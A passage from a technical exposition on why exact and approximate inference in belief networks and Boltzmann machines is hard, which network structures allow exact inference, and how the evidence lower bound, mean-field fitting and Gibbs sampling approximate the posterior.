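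Computing only the posterior probability of each hidden unit is no easier than computing the evidence, because a method that could do so for every network could also count solutions. In the three-switch puzzle, switch 2 is on with probability $4/5$. Given that, switch 1 is on with probability $1/2$, and given both, switch 3 is on with probability $1/2$. All three are therefore on with posterior probability $1/5$. Since the posterior is uniform over solutions, there must be five of them.

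### Is an approximate answer easier?

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Let $p$ be the true posterior probability and $V$ the estimate. In Huggins's definitions, $V$ is a relative approximation if

$$\frac{p}{1+\varepsilon} \le V \le p\,(1+\varepsilon),$$

and an absolute approximation if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of $p$. A relative approximation must be exactly zero when $p$ is zero, so it would reveal at once whether a puzzle has a solution.

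Estimating a probability to within a fixed absolute error is easy when nothing is observed. If we run the network forward from parents to children 10,000 times and count how often the variable comes on, the typical error is at most 0.005. With observations, this can fail because nearly all the runs may be inconsistent with them. Suppose a puzzle is solved by setting $n$ fair coins correctly and has an unknown number $N$ of solutions. Add one more fair coin, $y$, and an observed unit that comes on in two situations: $y$ is heads and the other coins solve the puzzle, or $y$ is tails and all the other coins are heads. (A chain of small AND and OR units can compute this, so no table becomes large.) The first situation covers $N$ settings and the second covers one, so given that the unit is on, $y$ is heads with probability $N/(N+1)$. This is 0 if the puzzle has no solution and at least $1/2$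 if it has one, so an estimate with an error below $1/4$ would tell us whether the puzzle can be solved.

According to Huggins, Dagum and Luby showed that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can give either kind of approximation with high probability in the general case, unless such algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Huggins also credits Roth with showing that relative approximation is #P-complete, whereas Long and Servedio describe Roth's result as NP-hardness. NP-hardness is more plausible, since a randomised algorithm with access to a solver for NP problems can approximate counts of this kind. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, show that several other relaxations practitioners often use to try to speed up counting do not help.

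The constructions above rely on units that behave like logic gates, with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, link the hardness to such extreme probabilities. Huggins describes their condition for avoiding it, which limits the ratio between the highest and lowest probability of each value of each variable over all settings of its parents. If this ratio is never too large, a randomised algorithm gives a relative approximation in polynomial time. A sigmoid unit meets the condition when its weights are small. For example, if the absolute values of its incoming weights add up to 3, the ratio is at most $e^3$, or about 20. For the fever unit with weights of 20, the ratio is about $10^{13}$, because that unit almost surely stays off when both causes are absent and almost never stays off when both are present.

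Inference can be hard even when the variables are really random, if there are many observations. Suppose a soft rule comes on with probability $3/4$ if the switches obey it and $1/4$ if they don't. Observing that it is on changes the odds that they obey it by only a factor of 3. But observing that twenty independent copies are all on changes the odds by $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion, which is nearly as good as a hard rule. Enough soft observations can therefore encode 3-SAT. Huggins concludes that determinism makes inference hard and that inference is tractable as long as the variables are really random, but this guarantee can hold only when there are few soft observations. A model of 28 by 28 pixel images has 784 observations per example.

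### The restricted Boltzmann machine

A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of observed units and one layer of hidden units, with connections only between the layers. Long and Servedio let every unit be $-1$ or $1$. Write $W_j$ for the weights into hidden unit $j$, $a_j$ for its bias, and $b$ for the biases of the observed units. For a given $x$, the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each hidden unit, so the sum over $2^m$ hidden settings becomes a product of $m$ factors:

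$$p(x) = \frac{1}{C}\; e^{b\cdot x}\prod_{j=1}^{m} 2\cosh\big(a_j + W_j\cdot x\big).$$

The posterior over the hidden units factorises in the same way. Given $x$, the hidden units are independent, so no explaining away occurs, and unit $j$ equals 1 with probability $\sigma\big(2(a_j + W_j\cdot x)\big)$. Computing these probabilities for 784 observed and 500 hidden units takes 392,000 multiplications. Before $x$ is observed, the hidden units generally depend on each other, whereas in a belief network with one hidden layer they are independent before the observation and dependent after it.

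The difficulty is now in computing $C$, which sums over the observed units as well. One layer can be summed out in closed form, but that leaves $2^{500}$ terms, about $3 \times 10^{150}$. Long and Servedio proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate $p(x)$ to within a factor of $e^{Kn}$, where $n$ is the number of observed units and $K$ is any constant. With $K = 1$ and $n = 784$, that factor is about $10^{340}$, although the theorem concerns growth with $n$ and doesn't establish hardness at any particular size. The numerator of $p(x)$ is easy to compute, so the hardness comes entirely from $C$.

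Their proof concerns the highest score $M$ that any joint setting reaches. With $n$ units in each layer and no biases, $C$ is a sum of $4^n$ terms, the largest of which is $e^M$, so

$$M \le \log C \le M + 1.39\,n.$$

If the weights are large enough that $M$ grows faster than $n$, the extra $1.39n$ becomes negligible relative to $M$, and $\log C$ closely approximates $M$. Noga Alon and Assaf Naor had already shown that approximating $M$ closely is NP-hard. The argument fails for small weights because $1.39n$ is much larger than the differences in $M$. Long and Servedio therefore require a bound on the weights that grows faster than linearly with $n$, and they suggest that machines may work well in practice because their weights are smaller than this.

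A second theorem shows that, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every NP problem, no such algorithm can turn the weights of an arbitrary restricted machine into a sampler whose distribution is within $1/12$ of the machine's own. The distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. This makes training harder, because the gradient of the log-likelihood contains an average over the machine's distribution. Contrastive divergence, for example, replaces that average with a short simulation that starts at the data.

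An unrestricted Boltzmann machine also lacks the easy posterior of a restricted one. If its hidden units are connected to each other, fixing $x$ leaves another Boltzmann machine over them, with its own normalising constant. This machine could itself be restricted, so Long and Servedio's theorems apply directly to the posterior.

### Treewidth

How much computation inference takes depends a good deal on the graph. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) uses an example with four hidden variables, each with three equally likely values. Rules connect variable 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1, forming a ring. Three of the 81 possible settings satisfy all the rules, so the probability that all the rules hold is $3/81$.

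A computer doesn't need to list all 81 settings. Once variables 1 and 3 have values, variables 2 and 4 no longer affect each other, so it can sum over them separately. This takes 27 terms for each, or 54 in all. For a ring of 100 variables, removing them one at a time takes 98 steps of 27 terms, or 2,646 terms, while the full list has $3^{100}$, about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

How much this trick helps depends on the graph's treewidth. Treewidth is defined on the undirected graph made by connecting any two parents of the same child and ignoring the directions of the arrows. A tree decomposition covers this graph with groups of variables, arranged in a tree so that each connected pair of variables shares a group and the groups containing any one variable are connected in the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group, minus one, in the decomposition that makes this size smallest. A tree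 has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2. The standard exact method, junction-tree propagation, takes time linear in the size of the network and exponential only in the treewidth. Exact inference is therefore fast in chain-structured models, such as hidden Markov models, because their treewidth is low.

Neural networks are close to the worst case. If 100 hidden units all feed the same observed unit, they are all its parents, so they are all linked to each other and the treewidth is at least 100. A group of 101 binary variables has $2^{101}$ settings. The restricted Boltzmann machine with 784 and 500 units has treewidth 500, which matches the $2^{500}$ terms in its normalizing constant. But treewidth depends only on the graph, and the formulas at the units can make inference easier than the treewidth implies. The example of 30 infections with one symptom has treewidth 30, yet its answer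 can be computed on a pocket calculator.

Low treewidth is enough for efficient inference when the variables have few values. Kwisthout and colleagues asked whether it is also necessary. They began with a theorem by Dániel Marx about rule puzzles in which each rule connects two variables. The theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT needs exponential time. They then turned each puzzle into a belief network, with a unit for each rule and a set of AND units that combine the rules. One AND unit with every rule as a parent would have pushed up the treewidth, so they spread the AND over many small units along the tree of groups, which adds at most 3. The result is that no algorithm for arbitrary networks $B$ can run in time

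$$f(G)\cdot \|B\|^{\,o(t/\log t)}$$

unless the hypothesis is false. Here $\|B\|$ is the size of the network, $G$ is its graph without arrows, $t$ is the treewidth and $f$ is any computable function. The exponent on the network's size has to grow almost in proportion to the treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues left open whether special structure, such as a planar graph or a particular pattern of arrows, could allow faster algorithms.

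### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis with algorithms that count solutions, so the same algorithms also speed up inference, at least in theory. In a belief network of $n$ fair coins and rules of bounded length, the evidence equals the number of solutions divided by $2^n$, and that number can now be computed in $2^{o(n)}$ steps. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a formal version of the result in the proof checker Lean.

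Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's methods with the three-switch puzzle. They replace switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of $1-T$ parts of switch 2 and $T$ parts of switch 3. The sum that used to count solutions now equals $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two unconnected parts. These have 3 solutions and 1 solution, so the sum is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The slope there is $-2$, so following the line back to $T = 0$ gives 5, the number of solutions to the original puzzle. Large puzzles give a curve of high degree instead of a line. To reconstruct it from only a few values of $T$, the method also uses the slope and higher rates of change at each value, which take the most computation.

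The theorem of Kwisthout and colleagues therefore rests on a false premise and no longer supports its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, since nobody has found an inference algorithm that beats the bound. Cooper's theorem and the #P-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis, so they are unaffected. Kwisthout and colleagues noted in 2010 that a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would contradict the hypothesis but not the belief that P differs from NP, and Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, confirms that the P versus NP question is still open.

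A weaker assumption recovers part of the lost result. The clique problem is to decide whether a graph contains $k$ vertices that are all connected to each other. As a rule puzzle, it has $k$ variables whose values are vertices, and a rule for each pair of variables that requires an edge between their values. The construction of Kwisthout and colleagues turns this puzzle into a belief network of treewidth at most $k+2$. If inference took $f(t)$ steps times a fixed polynomial in the network's size, then the clique problem could be solved in $g(k)$ steps times a fixed polynomial in the graph's size, for some function $g$. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, an assumption known as FPT ≠ W[1], and the refutation doesn't affect it. Under this assumption, the exponent must still grow with the treewidth, though the argument doesn't show how quickly. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under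 FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) recovers several other old bounds from the same assumption, including some in terms of treewidth.

For binary variables, an older conjecture gives a stronger lower bound. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which says that no algorithm solves logic puzzles of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis because they reduce the exponent by less than a factor of $L^{\varepsilon}$. The network that encodes a 3-SAT puzzle has a treewidth of at most a constant times the puzzle's length. If the hypothesis holds, the paper's general theorem on reductions then implies that no algorithm can do inference in every network of treewidth $t$ in $2^{t^{0.99}}$ steps times a polynomial. The $2^t$ steps of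 junction-tree propagation would therefore be close to the best possible for arbitrary networks.

Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated the input size at which OpenAI's algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version with the best bound tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Dias and Lima found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proved running time drops below the $2^n$ of exhaustive search only once the number of variables and clauses has more than 300 million digits.

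## For which networks is exact inference possible?

Exact inference is possible when a model's structure breaks the difficult integral or sum into small pieces. Inference over weights is exact when only the last layer is uncertain, when the layers are infinitely wide, or when the network has no nonlinear units. Inference over hidden states is exact when the states form a simple enough chain. Each of these models lacks something that people want from a neural network.

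### A Gaussian output layer

Suppose we fix every weight except those of the last layer. The fixed layers turn an input $x$ into a vector of features $h(x)$, and the output is $w \cdot h(x)$, which is linear in the remaining weights. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a Gaussian prior of variance $\tau^2$ on each weight, this is ordinary Bayesian linear regression. Let $H$ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the training examples, and $y$ the vector of training outputs. The posterior is a Gaussian with covariance $S$ and mean $\mu$:

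$$S = \Big(\frac{H^\top H}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\tau^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,S H^\top y .$$

At a new input $x_*$, the network's output has mean $\mu \cdot h(x_*)$ and variance $h(x_*)^\top S\, h(x_*)$. With 1,000 features and 50,000 examples, the whole calculation takes about $5 \times 10^{10}$ operations, which a laptop can do in a few seconds.

The same prediction has a second form, which Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, use as their starting point. Define the kernel $k(x, x') = \tau^2\, h(x) \cdot h(x')$, which is the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. Let $k_{DD}$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $k_*$ the vector of values between $x_*$ and each training input. Then

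$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (k_{DD} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (k_{DD} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

The features now appear only through the kernel, so their number no longer matters and can even be infinite.

The drawback is that the features can't adapt to the data. Take a network with the single feature $\max(x, 0)$, so that $f(x) = w \max(x, 0)$, with $\sigma^2 = \tau^2 = 1$ and one observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 1$. The posterior for $w$ has mean 1 and variance 0.5. At $x = 3$ the prediction is 3 with variance 4.5, which is sensible. At $x = -1$ the prediction is 0 with variance 0, even though there is no data there, because the only feature is zero. The variance formula also doesn't contain $y$, so for fixed $\sigma$ and $\tau$ the stated uncertainty about the function is the same however badly the model fits the outputs.

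In practice, people often take the features from a trained network, as in the last-layer Laplace approximation. Inference is then exact for the last layer but ignores uncertainty about the earlier layers.

### Infinitely wide networks

In the 1990s, Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The result follows from the central limit theorem, because the output is a sum of independent contributions, one per hidden unit. The output's variance stays finite if the prior variance of each output weight is $\sigma_w^2$ divided by the number of units.

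The argument is harder for networks with several hidden layers, because the inputs to the second hidden layer are only approximately Gaussian at any finite width. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by taking the layer widths to infinity one at a time. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves convergence to a Gaussian process when the layers widen together, at any relative rates, for any continuous activation that grows at most linearly.

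The kernel of the limiting process follows from a recursion over layers. For inputs with $d$ entries and biases of variance $\sigma_b^2$,

$$k^{0}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}, \qquad k^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation, and $(u, u')$ is a pair of Gaussian variables with mean zero and the variances and covariance that $k^{l-1}$ gives for $x$ and $x'$. The integral over millions of weights has become one two-dimensional integral per layer for each pair of inputs. For ReLU, Lee and colleagues give this integral in closed form. If $u$ and $u'$ have variances $q$ and $q'$ and correlation $\cos\theta$, then

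$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big] = \frac{\sqrt{q\,q'}}{2\pi}\,\big((\pi-\theta)\cos\theta + \sin\theta\big).$$

The regression formulas above, with $k^L$ as the kernel, then give the exact predictive mean and variance for a network with $L$ hidden layers.

For example, suppose $\sigma_b^2 = 0$, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, and two inputs are at right angles, scaled so that each output has prior variance 1. The prior correlation between their outputs is 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three. If we observe $y = 2$ at the first input, with noise of variance 1, the prediction at the second is 0.32 with variance 0.95 for one hidden layer, and 0.60 with variance 0.82 for three. Lee and colleagues note that, for ReLU, the correlation between every pair of inputs tends to 1 as depth grows. In a very deep network, the remaining differences are too small for the computer to represent,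 and accuracy falls to chance.

With standard algorithms, solving the linear system takes about $N^3/3$ operations for $N$ training examples. It takes $4 \times 10^{13}$ operations and 20 gigabytes of memory for 50,000 examples, and $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations and 8 terabytes for a million.

These processes did well compared with the fully connected networks of their time. Lee and colleagues treated classification as regression on the class labels. With 50,000 training images of handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), their process reached 98.8% accuracy, against 98.6% for the best network they trained by gradient descent. On small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the process reached 55.7% and the network 53.1%, while convolutional networks were already above 90%.

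Matthews and colleagues tested how closely the limit matches the exact posterior of a finite network. They ran long MCMC simulations, which draw samples from the posterior by a random walk, on networks with three hidden layers of 50 units. The networks' predictions agreed closely with those of the Gaussian process on five of six data sets. On the sixth, about the water resistance of yacht hulls, the finite network had a clearly better log predictive density. One simulation took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds. No data set had more than 100 training examples, so it remains unclear how good the match is for larger problems.

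The infinite network loses feature learning, the ability of hidden layers to adapt to the task. At finite width, the kernel of the last hidden layer is an average over its units and varies with the hidden weights. Given those weights, the regression formulas are exact, so the full posterior prediction is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible kernel. Bayes' rule gives more probability to kernels that explain the training outputs well. As the width grows with the number of examples fixed, the kernel varies less and less. In the limit it is fixed, so the training data cannot change it. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) studies priors that make the weights depend on one another, so that the kernel stays random even at infinite width. The limiting posterior is then again a mixture of Gaussians, and using it requires averaging over random matrices.

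### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices with no activation in between, so it computes $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ is the product of the matrices. The posterior over the weights isn't Gaussian, but the kernel at finite width is simple enough to integrate over.

Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks*, write the prior for a network with one output and $L$ hidden layers as follows. Under Gaussian priors, $\theta$ has the same distribution as a Gaussian vector multiplied by $\sqrt{Q}$, where $Q = Q_1 Q_2 \cdots Q_L$. Each $Q_\ell$ is an average of as many squared standard Gaussian variables as layer $\ell$ has units, so it is close to 1 in a wide layer. For a given $Q$, the model is Bayesian linear regression with its prior variance multiplied by $Q$, so the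 formulas above apply. The exact prediction averages over $Q$:

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, D, Q)\,p(Q \mid D)\,dQ, \qquad p(Q \mid D) \propto p(D \mid Q)\,p(Q).$$

For a network with 1,000 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 units, this formula replaces an integral over about 3 million weights with an integral over three numbers. Bassetti and colleagues also cover convolutional networks and networks with several outputs, where each $Q_\ell$ is a matrix with one row per output.

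Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, had earlier solved the case with one output and no noise. They express the evidence and the predictive distribution through Meijer G-functions, a family of special functions, for any depth, widths and training set. In their solution, the mean prediction at every depth comes from the shortest vector $\theta$ that fits the data. Depth affects only the uncertainty about directions of input space that the training inputs don't cover.

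For wide networks this effect depends only on the effective depth, which is the number of hidden layers times the number of examples divided by the width. Ten hidden layers of 10,000 units with 1,000 examples have an effective depth of 1. Suppose $\theta$ has expected squared length 1 under the prior, while the training data indicate 4. By Hanin and Zlokapa's equation, the predictive variance in an uncovered direction is then 2.2 times its value without hidden layers at effective depth 1, and 3.6 times at effective depth 10. As the effective depth grows, this ratio approaches 4, the value that maximises the evidence. Without hidden layers, it would stay at 1 however clearly the data indicated a longer $\theta$.

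This is a narrow form of feature learning, because with one output the data can adjust only an overall scale. A more serious limitation is that the network can compute only linear functions. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) notes that deep linear networks are therefore misspecified for many data-generating processes, meaning that no setting of their weights describes the data correctly.

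Hanin and Jiang extended this work to nonlinear networks in May 2026, but without an exact solution at finite size. They hold the number of examples fixed while depth and width go to infinity in proportion, and they make the activation closer to a straight line as the network grows, since otherwise the limit is degenerate. Even then, the limiting equations have no known closed-form solution in general. They solve the equations for small effective depth, where, to first order, the prediction is that of a kernel method whose kernel depends on the training data.

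### Chains of hidden states

For hidden states the best-known exact case is the hidden Markov model. A hidden state $z_t$ takes one of $K$ values at each of $T$ time steps. Each state depends only on the one before it, and each observation $x_t$ depends only on the current state. The evidence is a sum over all possible paths:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{z_1,\dots,z_T} p(z_1)\,p(x_1\mid z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\,p(x_t\mid z_t).$$

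There are $K^T$ paths. However, $z_1$ appears in only three factors, $p(z_1)$, $p(x_1 \mid z_1)$ and $p(z_2 \mid z_1)$, so we can sum over it first, once for each value of $z_2$, and never consider it again. The same step then removes $z_2$, and so on along the chain. Let $\alpha_t(j)$ be the joint probability of the first $t$ observations and the state $z_t = j$. It starts at $\alpha_1(j) = p(z_1 = j)\,p(x_1 \mid z_1 = j)$, and then

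$$\alpha_t(j) = p(x_t \mid z_t = j)\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_{t-1}(i)\;p(z_t = j \mid z_{t-1} = i).$$

The evidence is the sum of $\alpha_T(j)$ over $j$, and dividing $\alpha_T(j)$ by it gives the posterior for the last state. A similar pass backwards through the sequence gives the posteriors for the earlier states. Each step combines $K$ old values with $K$ new ones, so the total is about $T K^2$ operations. For $K = 10$ and $T = 100$ that is $10^4$ operations, compared with $10^{100}$ paths. Exact inference is feasible here because the chain has low treewidth.

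The recursion stays exact even if large neural networks compute the transition and observation probabilities, because it uses only the values of those probabilities. The limitation is the number of states. With 10 states, the model can carry at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information about the past from one step to the next. A layer of 100 binary units with arbitrary transitions would have $K = 2^{100}$ states, and each step would take about $10^{60}$ operations.

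The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, is the equivalent for continuous states. The state is a vector that moves linearly, $z_t = A z_{t-1} + \text{noise}$, and the observation is $x_t = C z_t + \text{noise}$, with Gaussian noise of covariance $Q$ in the first equation and $R$ in the second. The sums become integrals of Gaussians, so the posterior for the current state is always a Gaussian, and a mean $m$ and covariance $P$ describe it completely. Each step first predicts, then corrects:

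$$m^- = A m_{t-1}, \qquad P^- = A P_{t-1} A^\top + Q,$$

$$G = P^- C^\top (C P^- C^\top + R)^{-1}, \qquad m_t = m^- + G\,(x_t - C m^-), \qquad P_t = (I - G C)\,P^- .$$

The gain $G$ sets how far a new observation moves the estimate. If the state is a single number and $A$, $C$, $Q$ and $R$ are all 1, the gain settles at 0.618, so each new estimate is 62% the latest reading and 38% the previous estimate. A state of 100 numbers takes a few million operations per step, while 100 binary units take $10^{60}$. This efficiency depends on linearity. If a neural network replaces the matrix $A$, the predicted distribution is generally no longer Gaussian after one step, so a mean and covariance can't fully describe it.

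### Models designed to have no hidden posterior

Autoregressive models, a class that includes most large language models, have no hidden random variables. They write the probability of a sequence as a product of conditional probabilities,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A network computes each factor as a set of probabilities, adding up to one, for the possible next words. It therefore gives the exact probability of a whole text, and training can maximise that probability directly. Exact inference becomes intractable again for any question that doesn't follow the order of the factors. For example, if ten words are missing from the middle of a text and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, computing the exact posterior over the missing words requires a sum over about $10^{47}$ combinations.

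Normalising flows do have a hidden variable $z$, usually a standard Gaussian vector, but they turn it into the observation with an invertible function, $x = g(z)$. Given $x$, the only possible hidden state is $g^{-1}(x)$, so the posterior is a single point and the evidence needs no integral:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(g^{-1}(x)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial g^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right| .$$

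The determinant accounts for how much the function stretches or compresses space. Computing it for a general function of $d$ variables takes about $d^3$ operations, so designers use layers whose determinants are easier to compute. A coupling layer, for example, splits its input into halves $a$ and $b$, leaves $a$ unchanged and replaces $b$ with $b\,e^{s(a)} + t(a)$, where $s$ and $t$ are neural networks. Inverting the layer means computing $s(a)$ and $t(a)$ again, subtracting $t(a)$ and dividing by $e^{s(a)}$, so the networks never need to be inverted. The layer's log-determinant is the sum of the entries of $s(a)$, with its sign reversed for the inverse. But $z$ must have as many dimensions as $x$, so a flow can't summarise a 784-pixel image in 20 numbers.

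Both designs remove only the posterior over hidden states. The posterior over their weights is as hard to compute as any other network's, and people usually train a single setting of the weights instead.

### Sampling with a guarantee

A method that samples the posterior in a provably reasonable time would be nearly as useful as a formula. McDonald and Barron offer one for the network with one hidden layer whose curvature they calculated. This network has $K$ units with $d$ input weights each, fixed output weights of $\pm V/K$ and a smooth activation such as tanh. The prior is uniform over weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 for each unit.

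The obstacle is the part of the log posterior's curvature that contains $\psi''$, the second derivative of the activation, because it can be positive. McDonald and Barron introduce an auxiliary variable for every example $i$ and unit $k$,

$$\xi_{ik} = w_k \cdot x_i + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } 1/\rho .$$

Adding the auxiliary variables $\xi$ doesn't change the posterior over the weights, because discarding $\xi$ from a joint sample of $w$ and $\xi$ leaves a sample from that posterior. But conditioning on $\xi$ adds $-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\sum_{i,k}(\xi_{ik} - w_k\cdot x_i)^2$ to the log density of the weights. This term curves downward, and if $\rho$ is large enough, it outweighs any upward curvature in the rest of the log density everywhere. The posterior over the weights given $\xi$ is then log-concave, so fast samplers exist for it.

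To use this, one must first draw $\xi$ from its own distribution, which could have many peaks too. If $\rho$ is very large, $\xi$ almost determines the inputs to the units and inherits the peaks of the original posterior. McDonald and Barron show that the distribution of $\xi$ is log-concave if, given $\xi$, every combination $\sum_{i,k} u_{ik}\,w_k \cdot x_i$ with $\sum_{i,k} u_{ik}^2 = 1$ has variance below $1/\rho$. They prove that this holds, after excluding some very unlikely values of $\xi$, when

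$$K d \ge C\,(\beta N)^2 ,$$

where $\beta$ is one over the noise variance and $C$ depends on $V$, the activation and the range of the outputs. A second condition limits $K$ to roughly $\beta N$ divided by a logarithm. The sampler draws $\xi$, then draws the weights given $\xi$, and each step involves only a log-concave distribution.

The conditions are hard to meet. For $V = 1$, outputs between $-1$ and $1$, and an activation like tanh, $C$ is several hundred. With 1,000 examples and noise of variance 1, the network needs hundreds of millions of weights, but the second condition allows only about 40 units, so each unit needs more than ten million inputs. McDonald and Barron point out that one can reach this number by repeating the inputs, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. But with $r$ copies of each input, the prior variance of the total weight on each original input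 shrinks by a factor of $r$, so the prior increasingly favours functions close to zero.

They suspect that the square in the condition is an artefact of their proof. If conditioning on $\xi$ never makes the weights more spread out than under the prior, then $Kd$ only has to grow in proportion to $\beta N$, and about 4,000 weights would be enough in the example. The earlier *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) proves the analogous statement about the spread of the weights for Gaussian priors when the sampler adds one unit at a time, but in that setting $\xi$ is provably log-concave only if the prior is narrow. The statement is still a conjecture for the uniform prior.

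The sampling guarantee also doesn't ensure good predictions. McDonald and Barron bound the prediction error for a different prior, in which every weight is a multiple of $1/M$. Those bounds require $MK$ to grow more slowly than the number of examples, but their sampling proof for the same prior requires $M$ to grow faster than the number of examples. They write that they were "not able to combine" the two guarantees.

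## Which approximations made models with hidden states trainable?

Training a model with hidden states means changing its weights $w$ so that the evidence $p(x \mid w)$ of the training examples goes up. The gradient of the log evidence is an average over the posterior on the hidden states:

$$\nabla_w \log p(x \mid w) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid x, w)}\big[\nabla_w \log p(x, z \mid w)\big].$$

In a belief network, the gradient inside the brackets is easy to compute for any one setting of $z$. The posterior is hard to compute, and training needs it again for every example after every change in the weights. The methods that made such models trainable differ mainly in what they use instead of the exact posterior.

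### The evidence lower bound

Let $q(z)$ be any distribution over the hidden states. Bayes' rule gives $\log p(x) = \log p(x, z) - \log p(z \mid x)$ for every $z$. Subtracting and adding $\log q(z)$, then averaging over $q$, gives

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z)\big]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It contains the joint probability $p(x,z)$, which is easy to compute, instead of the posterior. The gap between the log evidence and the ELBO is the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed the log evidence. The log evidence doesn't depend on $q$, so any change in $q$ that raises the ELBO reduces this divergence by the same amount. Variational inference therefore replaces computing the posterior with an optimisation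 problem, maximising the ELBO over $q$.

Training can also raise the ELBO by changing the weights, but the log-likelihood may then fall, because only the log-likelihood minus the KL divergence is sure to rise (Hinton and Teh, 2001).

### A mean-field fit to two causes

In the example of the two infections, a simple $q$ loses the dependence that a fever creates between them. Each infection has a prior probability of 0.1, and a patient has a fever exactly when at least one is present. A mean-field $q$ treats the infections as independent, with probability $a$ for A and $b$ for B, so it gives "neither" the probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. Given a fever, the exact posterior probability of "neither" is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite unless $a$ or $b$ equals 1.

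If $a = 1$, infection A accounts for the fever, so the ELBO is highest when B stays at its prior, $b = 0.1$. The ELBO is then $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$, while the true log evidence is $\ln 0.19 \approx -1.66$, a gap of $\ln 1.9 \approx 0.64$. Setting $b = 1$ and $a = 0.1$ gives the same ELBO. Both solutions are wrong about both infections, since the exact posterior probability of each is 0.526.

The fit picks one explanation because of the order of the KL divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ heavily penalises a $q$ that gives probability to cases the posterior rules out, but only mildly penalises one that misses cases the posterior allows. The fit still picks one explanation if we replace the strict rule with the sigmoid unit that has a bias of $-10$ and weights of 20. If we force $a$ and $b$ to be equal, the best value is about 0.70, and the ELBO is only $-2.97$. The opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(p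 \,\|\, q)$, would choose 0.526 for each infection and give 22% of the probability to "neither".

The approximation also affects what a model learns. Suppose 19% of patients have a fever and training adjusts the two prior probabilities to maximise the average ELBO. The best setting is 0.19 for A and zero for B. The ELBO is then exact, because a fever implies A alone. The likelihood of the fever data is the same as before, but B is no longer a possible cause in the model.

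### Gibbs sampling and mean-field learning

Hinton and Sejnowski trained Boltzmann machines by sampling. In Gibbs sampling, the computer visits the units one at a time and switches each on with its probability given the current states of all the others, which is $\sigma(b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}s_j)$ in a Boltzmann machine. After enough visits, the states follow the right distribution. The gradient for the weight $w_{ij}$ is

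$$\langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\text{model}},$$

the average of $s_i s_j$ with the observed units fixed at a training example, minus its average when all units run freely. Each average needs its own long run of Gibbs sampling, because the normalising constant also depends on the weights.

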